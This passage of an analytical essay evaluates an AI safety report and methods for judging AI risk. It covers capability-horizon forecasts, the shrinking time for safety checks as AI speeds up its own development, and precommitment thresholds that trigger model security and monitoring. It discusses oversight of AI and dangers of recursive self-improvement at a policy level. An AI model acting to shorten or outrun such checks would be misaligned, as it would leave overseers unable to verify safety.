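The report is weakest on the future. It describes three plausible paths for AI progress by 2030, in which progress slows or stops, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins summarises four more detailed scenarios that the report takes from the OECD, ranging from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at remote work. The three paths are useful to a planner who had assumed only one of them, but together they cover every possibility, so nothing that happens by 2030 could show the range to be wrong. To learn from it, readers would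 need to know which signs to expect first on each path.

The report also doesn't fully weigh risks against safeguards. It covers both at length, but the plainest comparison is in a statement by its chair, Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Vietnam Investment Review. He called the gap between the pace of technology and "our ability to implement effective safeguards" a critical challenge, but he gave no measure of the gap, so readers couldn't use his statement to tell whether it had widened a year later.

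### Where the method runs short

AI companies are too young to have settled habits, and a model may be obsolete within a year and replaced by one that behaves differently. The assessor can still examine what the companies do when a safety test delays a product, and some of their incentives should last, such as the advantage of releasing a model before a competitor. The bias of current training methods toward checkable answers may also outlive any particular model. But a new method could end that bias without the turnover of senior officers that changing a military's habits can require.

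Conditions also change within months. On 14 January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest year-end time horizon, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By 5 March she thought her software forecasts looked much too conservative, and by November Astra was at roughly her 80th percentile. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by more than 60 percent in 11 weeks, the length of METR's assessment at Anthropic. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave this pace of change as their reason for publishing an update between annual editions of the Safety Report.

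An assessor could partly keep up with fast AI development by revising the figures every quarter and the account of causes once a year. But faster development also leaves less time to act on a finding. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, warns that if each model helps to build the next one sooner, developers have less time to check that each is safe. If a thorough check takes two months, a company that finishes a model every six months would be checking for a third of the time, and one that finishes a model every three months would be checking for two-thirds of it. If models arrive faster than every two months, the checks either overlap or get shorter.

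There are no past AI catastrophes to compare, but analysts can study near misses, such as the Hugging Face break-in, to learn which safeguards failed. A rise in the number of near misses may simply reflect more people using AI.

It is harder to tell how far AI is from being dangerous than to tell that it is becoming more capable. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a person one month, or about 167 working hours. If the length of task it can complete starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach that level in about seven months. If the dangerous level is ten years of work, or 20,000 hours, it would take 32 months. At the slower doubling time of 196 days, these times become 13 months and almost five years. There may also be no such level, since danger depends on what a system tries to do and what it has access to. Better data on the trend would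 narrow these ranges, but we can't learn where the danger begins from any trend in capability.

### Decisions that need no probability of catastrophe

Several useful decisions don't depend on how likely disaster is. A government that learns there is no agreed measure of supervision can pay to develop one. OpenAI thinks AI companies should have to track and publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up its own development. Such a rule would impose little burden, and even an official who thinks catastrophe very unlikely would want to know if that view was wrong. Similarly, ordinary crime alone would justify helping hospitals install security fixes sooner.

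A diagnosis can also trigger a commitment made in advance. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. Nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe when the threshold is reached. The people who chose it must have had some view of the danger, but they could settle that view before a valuable product was waiting for release.

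Applying such a rule still requires a judgment about the present. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached the threshold. METR estimated that the speed-up in October was about twofold, with 1.3 and 3 both possible, and thezvi quotes Cotra, who works at METR, as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The rule would be easier to apply if it specified how sure Anthropic had to be. If unnecessary safeguards would do much less harm than late ones, the company could act as soon as a twofold speed-up was reasonably likely.

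A diagnosis is not enough to justify a decision as costly as halting development of the most capable models for several years. Suppose, with invented figures, that a halt would cause a loss of 1 unit, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and the halt would reduce the chance of catastrophe by a fifth. The halt is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 0.5 percent (1 ÷ (0.2 × 1,000)). Two officials could agree that supervision is falling behind, and why, but they should make opposite decisions if one puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the other at 10 percent.
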